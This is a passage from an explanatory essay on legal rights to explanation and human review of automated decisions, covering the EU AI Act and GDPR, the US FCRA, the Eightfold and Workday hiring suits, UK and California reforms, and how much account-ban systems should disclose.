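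The Act's list of relevant uses includes hiring, credit scoring, policing, and decisions about students. A parole board in Europe that considered a risk score would probably have to explain the score, even though people made the final decision. Suspending a customer of an online service for suspected misuse is not on the list, so Article 86 probably does not help Maya.

It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU has postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new date covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the listed systems high-risk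 is in one of the postponed sections. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before 2 December 2027. That argument seems plausible, and a court may have to settle the question.

### Article 22 could still change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several digital laws, including the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the proposal would move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early draft from the member states' governments. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), that draft appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22.

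EU governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Article 22 therefore remained unchanged in early December 2026, and negotiators could still restore the Commission's version.

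Other changes could matter to people who dispute their scores. Netzpolitik's *Digitaler Omnibus* describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data rights. Uber drivers have requested their data to defend their rights at work.

### Correcting a credit file in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act mainly covers companies that collect and supply information about people for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and the like. If a person disputes a fact in their file, the company must investigate, normally within 30 days, and delete or correct anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. A lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit score must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons.

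Suppose two people each have a credit score of 610, and a bank refuses both. The first person's file includes a missed payment by somebody with the same name. The agency deletes it, and the score rises to 660. The second person's file is accurate. That person can learn that high card balances and a short credit history lowered the score, but has no false entry to dispute. The score might still greatly overstate the risk for people with that kind of history.

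The Act does require agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. The second person could try an argument like Ewert's, that an agency's procedures are not reasonable if it never tests its scores on people like them. But it is far from certain that a US court would apply the rule to a score calculated correctly from correct facts.

An investigation may also involve very little checking. Orrick (2025) describes a lawsuit in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, alleged that a company sent an automated message to the source of the disputed information and adopted its answer, ignoring other relevant evidence. The judge let the FCRA claims go ahead, including claims that the company had failed to delete inaccurate or unverified information, but dismissed some related claims under a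 different law.

### Is a job applicant's score a consumer report?

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, want to extend these rights to hiring software. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. If that score is a "consumer report", employers need an applicant's written permission before obtaining it, and must give the applicant a copy before using it to reject them.

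The complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that the company builds profiles from sources such as social media, location data and internet activity, and that applicants have no meaningful chance to review or dispute the result. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels an applicant a "team player" or "introvert" before any human looks at the application.

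The plaintiffs have a reasonable argument from the wording of the Act. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* notes that the definition of a consumer report extends beyond creditworthiness to a person's character. According to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), the Act can apply to a company that isn't a traditional credit bureau if it assembles or evaluates information from outside sources and supplies it to others for a purpose the Act covers. The CFPB said in 2024 that this could include collecting data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. It has since withdrawn that guidance, but Congress has not changed the Act.

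Eightfold denies that it scrapes social media. The National Law Review suggests that an exemption might apply to information solely about dealings between the person and the company making the report. *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion article in TechTarget, argues more broadly that judges should not stretch a decades-old law to cover AI developers and should leave the matter to legislators.

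The case may depend more on where the data came from than on whether the software uses AI. If Eightfold only compares a CV with the employer's job description, it looks like a supplier of office software. If it adds information the applicant never gave the employer, it looks much more like a background-check company, and the law's age is then a weak objection to applying it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* similarly argues that an employer's duties can apply whether a recruiter or a machine-learning model makes the decision.

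According to AI CERTs, Eightfold moved the case from California state court to federal court on 2 March 2026 and had until 20 April to file a motion to dismiss. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the main question as open on 1 October, and no ruling on it seems to have been published since.

A victory would do more for an applicant whose profile lists the wrong job or mixes in somebody else's history than for one whose score of 2 out of 5 is based on accurate facts. The FCRA also doesn't require an agency to include risk scores or other predictors when it shows people their files. Applicants might still see the score through an employer's duty to provide a copy of the report, if the court decides that the score is itself the report.

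Another hiring case, *Mobley v. Workday*, relies on evidence about groups. Applicants allege that screening software disadvantages people because of their race, age or disability. Mills reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the claims to continue. The applicants don't have to prove that any one person's score was wrong, so statistical evidence suits their case better than it would suit a dispute over one score.

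### Newer rights to human review

The UK changed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits when they use sensitive information such as health data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a British user in Maya's position could argue that a ten-second confirmation isn't meaningful involvement.

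California's legislature passed a narrower bill, SB 947, at the end of August 2026. It would stop employers from relying only on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. An employer would have to verify the decision with other information, such as the person's work or a manager's evaluation. It would also have to tell the worker what data the system used and how to reach a human reviewer. The governor had until 30 September to act, and on 1 October Mills still listed the bill as awaiting a signature. If signed, it would take effect on 1 July 2027. It wouldn't cover Maya, because she is the company's customer and not its employee.

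Requiring verification of the decision may be more useful than having a human reviewer, because most of the bail judges chose their overrides badly. A reviewer who has to find separate evidence will at least learn something the score did not include.

### How much a company should have to reveal

Companies have good reasons to resist some of these demands. A competitor could copy a scoring method that took years to develop, and malicious users could learn to avoid detection. Suppose a spammer with 300 banned accounts under different names asks for an explanation of each one. If the company shows each time how the score would change without certain requests, the spammer can compare the answers and work out which patterns raise the score. The next 300 accounts will be harder to catch, and the company may have to tighten its rules in ways that catch more harmless people.

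But this danger depends on what the company reveals. If it announces that accounts less than a week old attract suspicion, an intruder only has to wait a week. The company can safely publish that a client's confirmation will usually get a security tester's account back, because an intruder would still have to find a real client. That fact is also more useful to Maya.

Human review also costs money. Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans and 398,000 appeals for the first half of 2026. If a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing every ban would have taken 1.9 million hours, or about 2,100 people working full time for six months. Reviewing only the appeals would have taken about 66,000 hours, or 73 people. Cost is therefore a strong argument against requiring a human to approve every ban, but a much weaker one against human review for people who ask for it. The company could reduce the work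 further by automatically checking facts such as a user's age.

These concerns justify different treatment for different information. Maya needs to see the requests that led to her suspension and know what evidence could reverse it. She has less need for the model's exact weights, which would not show whether the scores are right for security testers. A data protection authority could examine the weights and the confirmed results for testers in confidence, then tell her what it found.
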